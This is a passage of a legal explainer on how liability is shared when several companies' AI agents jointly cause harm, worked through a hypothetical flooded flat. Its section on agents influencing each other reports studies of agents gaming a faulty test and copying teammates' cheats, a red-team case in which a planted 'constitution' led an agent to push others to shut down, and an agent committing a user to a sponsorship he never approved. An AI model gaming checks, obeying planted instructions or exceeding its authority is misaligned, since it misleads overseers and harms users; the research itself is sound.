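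Germany has since caught up. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gives October 8 as the scheduled date of the Bundestag vote, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the law, which covers apps, cloud services and AI systems from December 9. Austria is still behind. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported five days before the deadline that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. France took more than ten years to transpose the 1985 directive, and Michot and Kristensen expect significant delays again, though they also expect French courts to interpret existing law in the light of the new rules. So a neighbour in Vienna may, for a while, have a weaker claim than Ben has in Hamburg.

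National laws will also differ in ways that matter to Ben. Finland's draft has no development risk defence, while Germany's and most others keep it. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the test for complex cases, so a victim there may only have to show that proof is difficult. It is uncertain whether the directive allows this, because it generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

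Some politicians want EU rules that go further. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, and Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) describes a split among lawmakers over bringing such rules back. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility across the companies behind an AI system.

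## When are several companies liable together?

In Hamburg, the EU directive makes the liable companies jointly and severally liable, so Ben can collect his whole loss from any one of them. In the United States, whether he can do this depends on the state and on how the companies came to be liable. If they are severally liable, each owes only its own share, and Ben loses the share of any company that cannot pay.

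Companies become jointly liable in two main ways. They can act in concert, which makes each of them answer for what the others did under the same plan, or they can make separate mistakes that together cause a single loss. A victim who cannot link one company's own mistake to the harm has reason to argue that the companies acted in concert. In *Chavers v. Gatke Corp* (2003), the California Court of Appeal listed concerted action among the theories that can make manufacturers jointly liable without the usual proof of causation, but added that American courts have given those theories a mixed reception.

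### What counts as acting in concert

The usual American rule is section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which appears in full in the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). A company is liable for harm that another's wrong causes to a third person if it

- commits a wrongful act in concert with the other, or under a common design with it;
- knows that the other's conduct is a breach of duty, and gives it substantial assistance or encouragement; or
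- gives the other substantial assistance in bringing about a wrongful result, and also breaches a duty of its own to the victim.

The Supreme Court of Vermont's *Lussier v. Bessette* (2010) discusses an example from the Restatement in which two drivers race each other on a public road and one of them hits another car. The driver who hit nobody is liable too, because he knew the race was dangerous and encouraged it by taking part.

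Other common-law countries have similar rules. In a case about the campaign group Sea Shepherd that later reached the UK Supreme Court, an English judge asked whether people had carried out their shares of a wrong "in furtherance of a common design". *Liability for Assisting Torts* (Cooper, 2017) explains that a common design needs an agreement, which can be tacit. Without an agreement, a helper is liable only for substantial and knowing assistance.

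### Is a shared protocol an agreement?

A, B and C all use A2A and rely on each other to follow it, but that is probably not a common design. In *Sindell*, a woman who had developed a tumour sued several makers of DES, a hormone drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. She could not tell which company had made what her mother took, so she argued, among other things, that the companies had acted in concert by relying on each other's tests and using the same formula. The Supreme Court of California rejected this argument because relying on each other's tests did not amount to a tacit understanding to test too little, and a drug's formula is a scientific constant.

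Companies negotiate a message format, so it is less fixed than a formula is. But A2A does not require anyone to leave out a frost limit. Ben would have a better argument if the companies behind a protocol had known that agents were losing users' limits and had agreed to do nothing about it.

Companies that independently make the same mistake have not made an agreement either. In *Rodarmel*, an asbestos case published by the Illinois Courts, there was evidence that two companies had, on their own initiative, claimed asbestos was safe or kept quiet about its dangers. The appeal court reversed the judgment against them, partly because nothing showed that they had agreed with anyone to do this during the relevant years. Similarly, if half the heating agents in a registry have no frost check, that alone does not show that their developers agreed to leave it out.

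The organisations that maintain the protocol or run the registry are even further removed. In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an internet provider was liable for its customers' music piracy. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court held that a provider is liable only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and internet access is not tailored to infringement because it has many lawful uses. The law firm Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* (2026) summarises the ruling as "knowing is not enough". The ruling concerns copyright and does not govern claims over burst pipes, but the maintainers of a general-purpose protocol would cite it. It would help a registry less if the registry had promoted agents it knew were unsafe.

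### Does accepting a task make C part of a plan?

A handoff looks more like an agreement, because C's agent accepted a task from A's agent and both worked towards a lower bill. *Lussier* suggests this is still not enough. Three hunters in Vermont walked through a wood to drive deer towards a fourth waiting in a field. Out of their sight, he looked at a tractor through his rifle scope, with the safety catch off and his finger on the trigger. The gun went off and killed the farmer in the cab.

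The farmer's estate sued the other three hunters and lost under every part of section 876. The three had agreed to hunt deer, but they did not know where their friend was pointing his gun and had no reason to suspect that he was breaking the rules of hunting. They also had no duty to supervise him.

Ben's case is stronger in one respect, because C's agent turned off the heating to carry out the plan, whereas the fourth hunter was not following the plan when he aimed at the tractor. But lowering a bill is lawful, and no company had all the facts that made this method dangerous. A had the frost limit, B had the assumption behind the forecast, and only C's agent had decided to turn the heating off completely.

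The Supreme Court of Vermont also considered a variation on the drag race in which one driver told the other that the road was closed for their race. The driver who was told this would not be liable for a collision, because he could not have foreseen it. C had much the same reassurance from a forecast that the flat would stay above freezing.

It is also unclear whose knowledge counts, because no person at any of the companies knew about the other two. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades between computer programs, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known. C's engineers knew that strangers would send their agent tasks, but not that A's agent would drop a limit or that Ben existed. B is even less likely to be part of a plan, because its agent sent a forecast to A's agent and never exchanged a message with C's. It is hard to see how B and C could have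 had even a tacit understanding.

The second part of section 876 also fails for lack of knowledge. A substantially assisted C by giving C's agent access to the thermostat, but A did not know that the agent had no frost check. The third part does not mention knowledge, so it is Ben's best option. A assisted C, and leaving out the frost limit was arguably A's own breach of duty to Ben. But if Ben can prove that breach and that it caused the flood, he can sue A for negligence without relying on section 876.

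The third part would make a difference only in a state that has abolished joint liability for separate mistakes but kept it for people who act in concert. Such states tend to define concert narrowly. Colorado requires people to consciously conspire and deliberately pursue a common plan, and Arizona requires a conscious agreement to commit an intentional wrong. Ana's case falls far short of both tests.

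Concert is more plausible in a fixed team. Suppose engineers from A and C had connected their agents on purpose, watched the pair lose frost limits in tests and released them anyway. They would resemble the defendants in an Ohio case that the Vermont judges discussed. Those defendants took turns firing a high-powered rifle into a pile of gravel, and a bullet ricocheted and hit a man unloading hay on a nearby farm. All the shooters were liable, whoever fired that shot, because they all knew about the gravel.

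### Separate mistakes, one flood

Ben does not need to prove a shared plan. Under section 875 of the same Restatement, people whose separate wrongs cause a single, indivisible harm are each liable for all of it, even if they did not know of each other. The usual example is two careless drivers who collide and injure a pedestrian.

Harm is divisible if a court has a reasonable basis for working out how much of it each wrongdoer caused. When two farmers' cattle trample a neighbour's crop, the court can divide the damage by counting each farmer's cattle. It can't divide the damage from Ben's flood this way, because the dropped frost limit and the missing check together caused the pipes to burst. If either mistake had been avoided, the flat would very probably have stayed dry.

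A court can still assign each company a percentage of the fault, but that percentage is not the share of the flood damage the company caused. If A was 20% at fault, it behaved less badly than the others or its mistake mattered less, but it may still have been a cause of all the damage.

This route depends on each company having done something wrong that contributed to the loss. A and C fit that description fairly well. B is less certain, because Ben would have to show that its agent should have stated its assumption and that A's or C's agent would have acted on the warning. (It is a separate problem if nobody can prove which agent caused the harm.)

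### Finding the point where the task left Ana's instructions

To divide fault, a court has to know what each agent did. Yiheng Yao's framework in *Acting with AI* offers a way to read the record of an interaction. Yao starts from section 876, as evidence that courts already know how to sort out harm from joint human activity, although the paper mostly resolves its own examples with other doctrines. The court picks out the step that did the harm and asks four questions about it:

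1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example because it was irreversible or affected outsiders?

One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The agent was pursuing his goal rather than one of its own, but he had never approved the sponsorship. Yao would first blame the companies that let an agent make such a commitment without asking the user. He would share the blame if he had knowingly let the agent spend freely.

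Ana does well under this test. Turning off the heating served the goal she had set, but her frost limit ruled it out. It also put a neighbour's property at risk, and nobody asked her to confirm the step.

The framework is harder to extend to three companies, because it was built for one user and one agent. A court could apply the four questions at each handoff. A's agent went beyond what Ana had authorised when it dropped the frost limit. C stayed within what A had authorised, because A's agent had asked for the biggest possible saving and handed over control of the thermostat. A court looking for where the task went beyond what was authorised would therefore identify only A.

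C's mistake was to carry out an authorised request without checking whether it was safe. Only the fourth question covers this, and Yao uses it to decide when an agent must ask for confirmation, not to classify the case. The question also does not settle whom C's agent should have asked, since it could reach A's agent but not Ana. B's forecast crossed no boundary. Used alone, the test would probably put too much fault on A and too little on agents that trusted what they received.

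Records are also a problem. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, and shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. That is reasonable when one company keeps the only log, but in Ana's case each company logs its own part. If C kept no log, a court could hold that against C, but holding it against B would be unfair. Yao says only that the evidence will become more complicated when there are several agents. Without the record of each handoff that Srinivasan calls for, any percentages a court assigns to the companies are close to guesswork.

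### Agents that change how other agents behave

Fault is harder to divide when agents behave differently in a team than they do alone, and experiments show that some agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program and was given a set of tests to check it, but one test was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade code that tricked the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

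Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

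Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the cheating first spread, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents had posted warnings.

These results may not apply directly to a heating bill. Every task was a programming problem, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 14 of the 17 used a single OpenAI model. The effect also depended on how much the agents shared. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation. A fresh agent that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, not far above the 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. Ana's team is more like the agents that received only notes, because A2A passes on messages and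 results but not a shared record of everyone's work.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a less controlled test in a more realistic setting. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. The agents had email accounts, file storage and access to a chat service. In one of the eleven main case studies, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow a "constitution" kept in a document that he could edit, then added harmful instructions to it. The agent tried to get other agents to shut down, and it sent the document to another agent without being asked. In another case, two agents told to reply to each other kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process.

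Agents sometimes influenced each other in useful ways. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt at manipulation, and the second agent became more cautious. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, so their study doesn't indicate how often they do.

Both studies matter for foreseeability. In negligence, a company usually has to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. After 2026, A will find it difficult to argue that nobody could have expected one agent's bad message to lead another astray, and C will find it equally difficult to argue that it could not have expected a bad message. So neither can easily call the other's mistake a freak event that breaks the link between its own mistake and the flood.

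The studies do much less to show that the companies acted in concert. The Vermont hunters presumably knew that guns can go off by accident. The court refused to hold them liable on that basis, because doing so would have come close to imposing strict liability for hunting in a group. A general awareness that agents influence each other is no more specific than what the hunters knew.

The results also make fault harder to divide. Suppose C's agent had a frost check but skipped it because A's agent had passed on an example of another heating agent successfully skipping its own. Both companies would share the fault, A for passing on the example and C for running an agent that copied it. Agents differ in how easily they copy, and developers can test for this. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. The harm would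 be no easier to divide. A court could not take the shares from the experiments either, because a rate across many agents does not establish what C's agent would have done in Ana's flat without the bad example.

### Dividing the loss when C cannot pay

Suppose a court finds all three companies negligent and assigns 20% of the fault to A, 30% to B and 50% to C. A court that gave more weight to the dropped limit would assign A a larger share. C is a small, uninsured company that can pay only 10,000.

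Under several liability, A owes 20,000, B owes 30,000 and C owes 50,000. C pays only 10,000, so Ben receives 60,000 and has to cover the other 40,000 himself.

Under joint and several liability, Ben receives all 100,000. He can collect 90,000 from A or B, and the company that pays can then claim contribution, the right to recover from the others what it paid beyond its own share. The remaining question is who bears the 40,000 that C cannot pay. If A and B split it in proportion to their fault, 20 to 30, A pays another 16,000 and B another 24,000.

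| Rule | A bears | B bears | C bears | Ben receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 20,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Joint and several, shortfall spread by fault | 36,000 | 54,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Joint and several, Ben collects from A and the shortfall stays there | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Joint and several, A and B share equally | 45,000 | 45,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

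The argument for joint liability is that somebody has to bear the risk that C is insolvent, and Ben is the only one of the four who did nothing wrong. The usual objection is that a company may pay far more than its share of the fault simply because it has money. The objection is especially strong for B, which would pay 54,000 when its own share is 30,000. B had no say in whether C joined the team and no chance to ask whether C was insured.

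Because A's software chose C, which is insolvent, it would arguably be fairer for A to bear the whole shortfall, so that A pays 60,000 and B only 30,000. The ordinary rules on contribution do not divide the loss this way, although a judge with discretion over the shares might take A's choice into account.

### American states divide the loss differently

Every state once held careless wrongdoers jointly liable for an indivisible harm. Since the 1980s, many have limited the rule, and some have abolished it. Four states show the range of outcomes if Ben sues all three companies for negligence.

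| State | Rule for damage like Ben's | Ben receives |
|---|---|---|
| California | Joint and several for economic losses, several for losses such as pain and suffering | 100,000 |
| Illinois | Joint and several for a defendant with at least 25% of the fault | 100,000, most of it from B |
| Texas | Joint and several only for a defendant with more than 50% of the fault | 60,000 |
| Florida | Several | 60,000 |

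In Illinois, A falls below the threshold and owes Ben only 20,000, while B is above it and can end up paying most of the loss. In Texas, C falls just short at exactly 50%. One more percentage point would make C liable for the full 100,000, but Ben would gain almost nothing, because C has only 10,000. Such a threshold helps a victim only when the company most at fault can pay, and in an open registry that company may well be a small developer.

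States also differ on how the companies should divide the damages among themselves. California courts spread an insolvent company's share among the others in proportion to their fault, which produces the 36,000 and 54,000 above. Massachusetts ignores relative fault and starts from equal shares.

Several liability becomes riskier for Ben as the chain of agents gets longer. In Florida and some other states, a defendant can ask the jury to assign part of the fault to a company that is not in court. If C's agent had passed the job to a fourth company that has since disappeared, A, B and C would all blame that company. Each percentage point the jury moved from A or B to the missing company would cost Ben 1,000. Points moved from C would cost him nothing unless C's share fell below 10%, because C can pay only 10,000.

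### Recovering a share from another country

Contribution is harder when the companies are in different countries. Suppose Ben lives in Hamburg, A is Californian, B is German and C is outside the EU. A pays Ben in full under German law and wants B and C to contribute.

The EU's Rome II regulation determines which country's law applies to torts. Under Article 20, a company that has paid the victim claims contribution under the same law that made it liable to the victim, so German law also governs A's claim. Section 426 of the German Civil Code starts from equal shares, but in cases like this courts usually adjust them to each company's responsibility. If one company's share can't be collected, the others cover it. A would probably end up paying about 36,000 euros and B about 54,000, much as in California.

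A claim for contribution can fail even when the victim's own claim succeeded. In a 2022 case before Britain's highest court, a British charity faced a claim over a baby's injury at birth in a German hospital. The charity wanted the hospital to contribute, but the hospital argued that the German deadline had passed. The court held that the English statute on contribution does not override German law where German law governs the claim for contribution. A company that waits for Ben's case to finish before pursuing the others could therefore be too late.

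C might try to avoid German law by naming another law in its terms for accepting tasks. Rome II lets businesses choose the law in advance, but only in an agreement they have "freely negotiated". It is doubtful that C's standard terms meet this condition if A's agent accepted them during a task and nobody at A read them.

A also has to collect the money. Courts elsewhere in the EU will enforce a German judgment without much formality, but a court in C's country will apply its own rules, and A may spend more on lawyers there than the 10,000 euros that C has. If a German court accepts that A cannot collect from C, A will bear 40,000 euros of the loss and B the other 60,000.

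## What if nobody can prove which agent caused the harm?

A court can assign 20% of the fault to A and 50% to C only if somebody can show what their agents did. Ben can prove from the surviving messages that A's agent left out the frost limit and that C's agent turned the heating off. Without those messages, he would know only that the heating went off and the pipes burst. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, said in CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) that it "needs to be easier to legally prove what caused AI harm".

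### What the records contain

A trace is a step-by-step record of what happened during a task. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected full traces of 220 failed tasks. For each step, a full trace records which agent acted, everything that agent received, what it produced and, where available, its exchanges with tools. The trace also lists the team's agents and their standing instructions and tools.

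Chen and colleagues could record all this because they ran every agent, but no company in Ana's team could do the same. Company A can keep a full trace of its own agent, but not of company C's. If C's agent considered frost and dismissed it, only C's records would show that. The thermostat may have a log too, but if A's agent used Ana's login, the log would name Ana as the person who turned off the heating.

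Missing information makes a failure harder to trace. When Chen and colleagues gave an AI tool the full traces, it found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the team, it found the right agent in 54% and the right step in 17%.

### How well software finds the faulty step

Researchers call the task of finding which agent caused a failure "failure attribution". Much of the work on it began with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark (a standard set of test cases) of 184 logs of failed tasks. In each log, experts marked the earliest step whose correction would have saved the task, and the agent that took it. AI models then tried to identify both. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model that read the whole log at once named the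 right agent in 48% of the longer logs but the right step in only 5%.

Newer models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the longer logs and the right step in 36%. In the shorter logs, it named the right agent in 67% and the right step in 51%.

Other gains come from choosing what the model reads. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, following recorded handoffs and details, such as numbers, that recur from one agent to the next. It gives the model a detailed record of only the steps these links connect. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, built from 1,140 failures that average 156 steps. The paper also introduces a method that checks whether an agent made a mistake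 itself or inherited it from an earlier instruction.

| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step | Did the method see the correct answer to the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 46% | Yes |
| 220 full traces | Chen and colleagues, re-running parts of the task | 67% | 33% | Yes |
| LongRCA Bench | Zhang and colleagues | 51% | 24% | No |

Always naming the most common culprit in each group of tasks would score 40%, which makes the 51% less impressive. Luo and colleagues' newer method scores about the same on LongRCA Bench, at 52% and 24%.

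Scores are much higher when researchers plant the errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 such failures. Its makers replay a successful run up to a chosen step, insert an error there, and keep the run only if the task then fails (*ReCast*, 2026). The method in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 91% of the text-based runs, but in only 27% of Chen and colleagues' natural failures.

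Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that planted errors can leave clues that have nothing to do with the mistake. In one group of runs, the agent's recorded reasoning almost always stopped right after the faulty step. Models trained on those runs found the error at least 99.7% of the time. When Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. An expert witness who relies on such a model should expect questions about which failures it has been tested on.

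Ben has to prove a particular careless act, so the name of an agent isn't enough. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that one model named the right agent in 60% of logs but the right step in 7%, and concludes that such a model often picks the right agent for the wrong reason. Nor does 70% accuracy prove that a finding in Ben's case is more likely than not to be true, because the figure is an average over other tasks, mostly research questions, and the researchers had one log covering the whole team.

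### Blame for a failed task is not legal cause

Who&When's experts looked for a step whose correction would have saved the task, which is close to what a court asks. The planted errors fit that question even better, because the original run succeeded without them. But these benchmarks record only the earliest cause, whereas a court can find several. The dropped frost limit and the missing check were both causes of the flood, but only the dropped limit would count under Who&When's rule.

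Researchers also disagree about whom to blame when one agent fails to catch another's mistake. Zhang and colleagues blame the instruction that already contained the error if the recipient simply carried it out, which here means blaming A. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent whose job was to catch the error, which would be C if a heating agent's job includes checking for frost. Whether it does is a question about C's duty of care, which a court can't settle by reading a log.

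People who read the same log often disagree as well. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators labelled the same failure, they chose the same agent 66% of the time and the same step 40%. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three hired experts differed over the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. It argues that several answers can be valid at once, and that AI models score badly partly because most tests accept only one. Accepting several answers is closer to the legal view, in which experts for A and C may blame different steps and both be right.

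All of these tests also start from a failed task. But Ana's heating bill went down, so A's agent may well have marked her task "completed".

### What would have happened without the mistake?

Under the usual but-for test, Ben has to prove that the flood would not have happened without the defendant's breach. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepts that opaque AI systems can make this hard to prove but, according to Mishcon de Reya, considers the problem no more severe than in other fields.

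The most direct evidence would come from running the task again with the mistake corrected. Chen and colleagues' tool did this for parts of a task, which raised its accuracy on the step from 30% to 33%. (Liao and colleagues' method also asks what a correction would have changed, but a model estimates the answer without re-running anything.)

Suppose experts restore Ana's frost limit, run the three agents 1,000 times, and find that C's agent keeps the heating on in 700 runs. A's omission was probably a cause of the flood, and if A was careless, Ben has a claim against it for his loss. If C's agent keeps the heating on in only 400 runs, the flood would probably have happened anyway. Ben's negligence claim against A fails completely, so he does not recover 40% of his loss from A. He would have to rely on his claim against C, whose agent ignored the limit in the other 600 runs.

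The experts would need all three agents as they were in January. A can preserve its own agent but not B's or C's.

### When no single mistake was necessary

The but-for test can also fail when everyone knows what happened. Suppose A's agent hires three heating agents from three companies, one for each room, and each carelessly lets its room go cold. The pipes freeze if at least two rooms are cold. If any one agent had done its job, the other two would still have frozen the pipes, so each company can say its mistake made no difference.

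English law deals with this through the doctrine of material contribution to damage. According to Mishcon de Reya, the doctrine applies when several parties each breached a duty of care and contributed to a single harm, and no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. The claimant then has to show only that a party's breach probably made a material (more than trivial) contribution. Courts already apply the doctrine to industrial disease and clinical negligence, and the Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" not to apply it to AI.

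The three heating companies meet these conditions, and it does not matter that software brought them together. Many American courts would reach a similar result by asking whether each mistake was a substantial factor in the flood. But Ben still has to prove what each agent did and that each company was careless. The doctrine helps when the facts are known and the but-for test gives an absurd answer. It is much less useful when the records are missing.

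A separate English exception goes further. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had breathed in asbestos while working for several employers and could not prove which employer's asbestos had caused their cancer. The House of Lords allowed them to recover damages from employers that had materially increased the risk. Mills & Reeve report that the Taskforce sees no reason why either approach could not apply to AI harms where the but-for test is impractical. Extending *Fairchild* to a flood would be a much bigger step, because English courts have largely confined it to asbestos-related disease.

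### When one of two careless agents did it

Suppose instead that A's agent gives both C and a fourth company, D, access to the thermostat. Neither company's agent checks for frost, and each sends a command to turn the heating off. A network fault loses one of the commands. The thermostat's log shows that the other arrived, but not which agent sent it. Ben can prove that one of the two agents froze the pipes, but the chance that it was C's is only 50%, and he needs to show that it is more than 50%.

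The California Supreme Court faced the same problem in 1948, in *Summers v. Tice*. Two men hunting quail both fired carelessly towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The court held that each shooter had to prove he had not caused the injury, and that both were liable if neither could.

Ben could use this rule if he shows that

- every defendant was careless towards him;
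- one of them caused the harm; and
- the possible culprits are few and, ideally, all in court.

C and D fit the rule well, but many runtime teams would not. If D's agent had a working frost check and sent its command because of an undetectable sensor fault, D was not careless, so the rule would not apply and Ben would be back to a 50% chance. The rule also fails if C's or D's agent might have passed the job to someone Ben cannot find. In *Sindell*, the case about the hormone drug DES, the California Supreme Court refused to apply *Summers* in its original form because any of about 200 companies could have made the drug and only a few were in court.

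Ben would have a similar rule in Hamburg, where section 830 of the German Civil Code makes each participant liable when nobody can tell whose act caused the damage. It covers part of what the EU product liability directive leaves to national law.

### When nobody knows what happened

Now suppose none of the companies has any records. Ben knows A's team was in charge of the heating, but he can't prove that any agent made a mistake.

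In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation with a new pain in his shoulder, and he later lost much of the use of his arm. He had been unconscious, so he could not say which doctor or nurse had hurt him. The California Supreme Court held that everyone who had controlled his body, or the instruments that might have caused the injury, could be called on to explain their conduct. At the retrial the staff testified that they had seen nothing go wrong, and the judge found all the defendants liable.

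The rule builds on an older one that lets a court infer carelessness when an accident does not normally happen without it. The harm must also come from something the defendants controlled, and the victim must not have contributed to the harm. Ben easily meets the last condition. But pipes also freeze because of power cuts and broken boilers, so he would first have to rule those out, perhaps with a plumber's report and the electricity company's records.

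Control is harder to prove. The surgical team worked around one patient, and its members would probably have seen what the others did. A, B and C could not see inside each other's agents, and B never had access to the thermostat. The patient had also put himself in the staff's care, whereas Ben had no dealings with any of the companies. Ana's position is closer to the patient's, because she was away and had left the flat to A's agent.

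American courts have mostly kept *Ybarra* to medical cases, and I doubt that many would extend it to companies that had never heard of each other. The rule would fit a fixed team better, because the members chose to work together and could have agreed on who kept the records. Even in an open search, a court could reasonably ask A to explain itself first, since A's agent chose the others and was the only one to exchange messages with all of them.

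### When nobody can identify the agent

Suppose A's agent did not record which heating agent it picked. Ben knows only that it was one of dozens in the registry.

The plaintiff in *Sindell* had the same problem, and the court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each maker had to pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved it had not made the DES her mother took. California courts later confirmed that each maker owes only its own share, so if Ben sued companies with 80% of the market, he would get at most 80,000.

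The makers had all used the same formula, so each one's share of sales was a fair estimate of its share of the harm. But heating agents differ, and one without a frost check is far more dangerous than one with a good check, even if both get the same amount of work. The rule might still suit companies that all ran the same defective open-source agent.

Measuring the market would also be difficult. A coordinating agent directly contacts the agent it has chosen, so the registry may have no record of who got the job. The registry ranked the candidates, so A's agent did not choose among them at random. Experts could give A's agent the same request many times and count how often it picks each heating agent, if the registry still has its old listings.

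Many American courts have refused to extend market-share liability beyond DES, and some reject it entirely. It would be far easier for A's agent to record the name of the agent it hired.

### A record at every handoff

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require every handoff between agents to leave a record of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. She argues that companies need to build these records in from the start, because investigators have struggled to reconstruct failures in automated trading and networks of connected devices.

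In Ana's case, such a record would show that the frost limit reached A's agent and was missing from its message to C's. It would also identify who sent the command in the case of C and D. It would not explain why C's agent turned the heating off completely, because that decision took place inside C.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for tracing provide much of the format. Each task has an identifier that every program passes on to the next. Each step also has its own identifier and a link to the step that started it, so an investigator can rebuild the sequence from several companies' logs. This works only if every company passes on the task's identifier and keeps its logs, and a company may prefer not to keep logs that it expects to help the other side in a dispute.

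Three objections deserve an answer.

The log of an average failure in LongRCA Bench is about 53,000 tokens long, roughly the length of a short novel, and costs almost nothing to store. Luo and colleagues' method needs about 22,000 tokens to analyse one. It costs more to keep millions of logs secure for the years that victims may take to sue. A rule could require short logs for harmless tasks and fuller ones when an agent controls equipment or money.

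**Privacy.** A log of Ana's task would reveal that her flat was empty for two weeks, which could help a burglar, so recording every message in a central database would be a bad idea. Each company could instead keep the messages it sent and received, and exchange only a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. The fingerprints would not reveal the messages, but comparing them would show whether a company had later changed its copy. In 2025, OpenTelemetry advised leaving the text of prompts and replies out of traces by default, partly because it can be sensitive. That protects Ana, but the trace would not show that the frost limit was missing.

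The trade-secret objection is weak for handoffs, since both companies have already seen the message, but much stronger for an agent's internal instructions and reasoning. Courts can limit who sees those, as the EU's disclosure rules allow. Regulators could therefore require a record of every handoff and leave courts to order the disclosure of internal traces, although an order is useless if the company never kept the trace.

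The EU's AI Act requires logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and an agent that adjusts a household thermostat is probably not one.

### An identity for every agent

Srinivasan also proposes a verifiable identity that connects each agent to its developer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and made agent identity and authentication a research priority. Its concept paper considers how to adapt existing identity management standards to teams of agents. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, is also working on agent identity. None of this obliges C to identify itself, and Srinivasan argues that a legal requirement is still needed.

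A signed agent card gives Ben only part of the proof he needs. He also needs to know that the agent on the card is the one that took the job, which C could prove by signing each result too. And he needs a legal name and address, since a signature from an anonymous developer doesn't help him sue.

Verified identities would have drawbacks. A hobbyist who shares a free heating agent might not want to register, and registration could favour large companies. Using the same identifier for Ana across tasks could also compromise her privacy. The identity should therefore belong to the agent and its developer, and messages should omit Ana's name unless the task requires it.

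It should also include the agent's version, because C may have updated the agent between the flood and the trial. If an update added a frost check, tests on the current version would make the old one look safe.

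## What do AI laws and bills say?

Most of the rules Ben has relied on so far are older than AI agents. Lawmakers have since passed or proposed rules specifically about AI. Ben needs to know whom each one holds responsible and whether it covers companies whose agents met during a task.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who is answerable | Rule for agents that met during a task |
|---|---|---|---|
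| California's AB 316 | In force | Nobody new, but defendants lose an excuse | None |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Companies that supply or use AI, to regulators | None, but some suppliers need written agreements |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Voluntary guidance | Organisations that deploy agents | Advice only |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Announced October 2026 | Operators and developers of agents that hack | None reported |
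| CLAIM Act (US) | Draft, October 2026 | Developers | None reported |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | In the Senate since September 2025 | Developers, and sometimes deployers | None, but one clause might make A pay for C |

### California rules out one excuse

Under AB 316, which has applied since January 1, 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Baker McKenzie notes that defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the share of blame that belongs to someone else).

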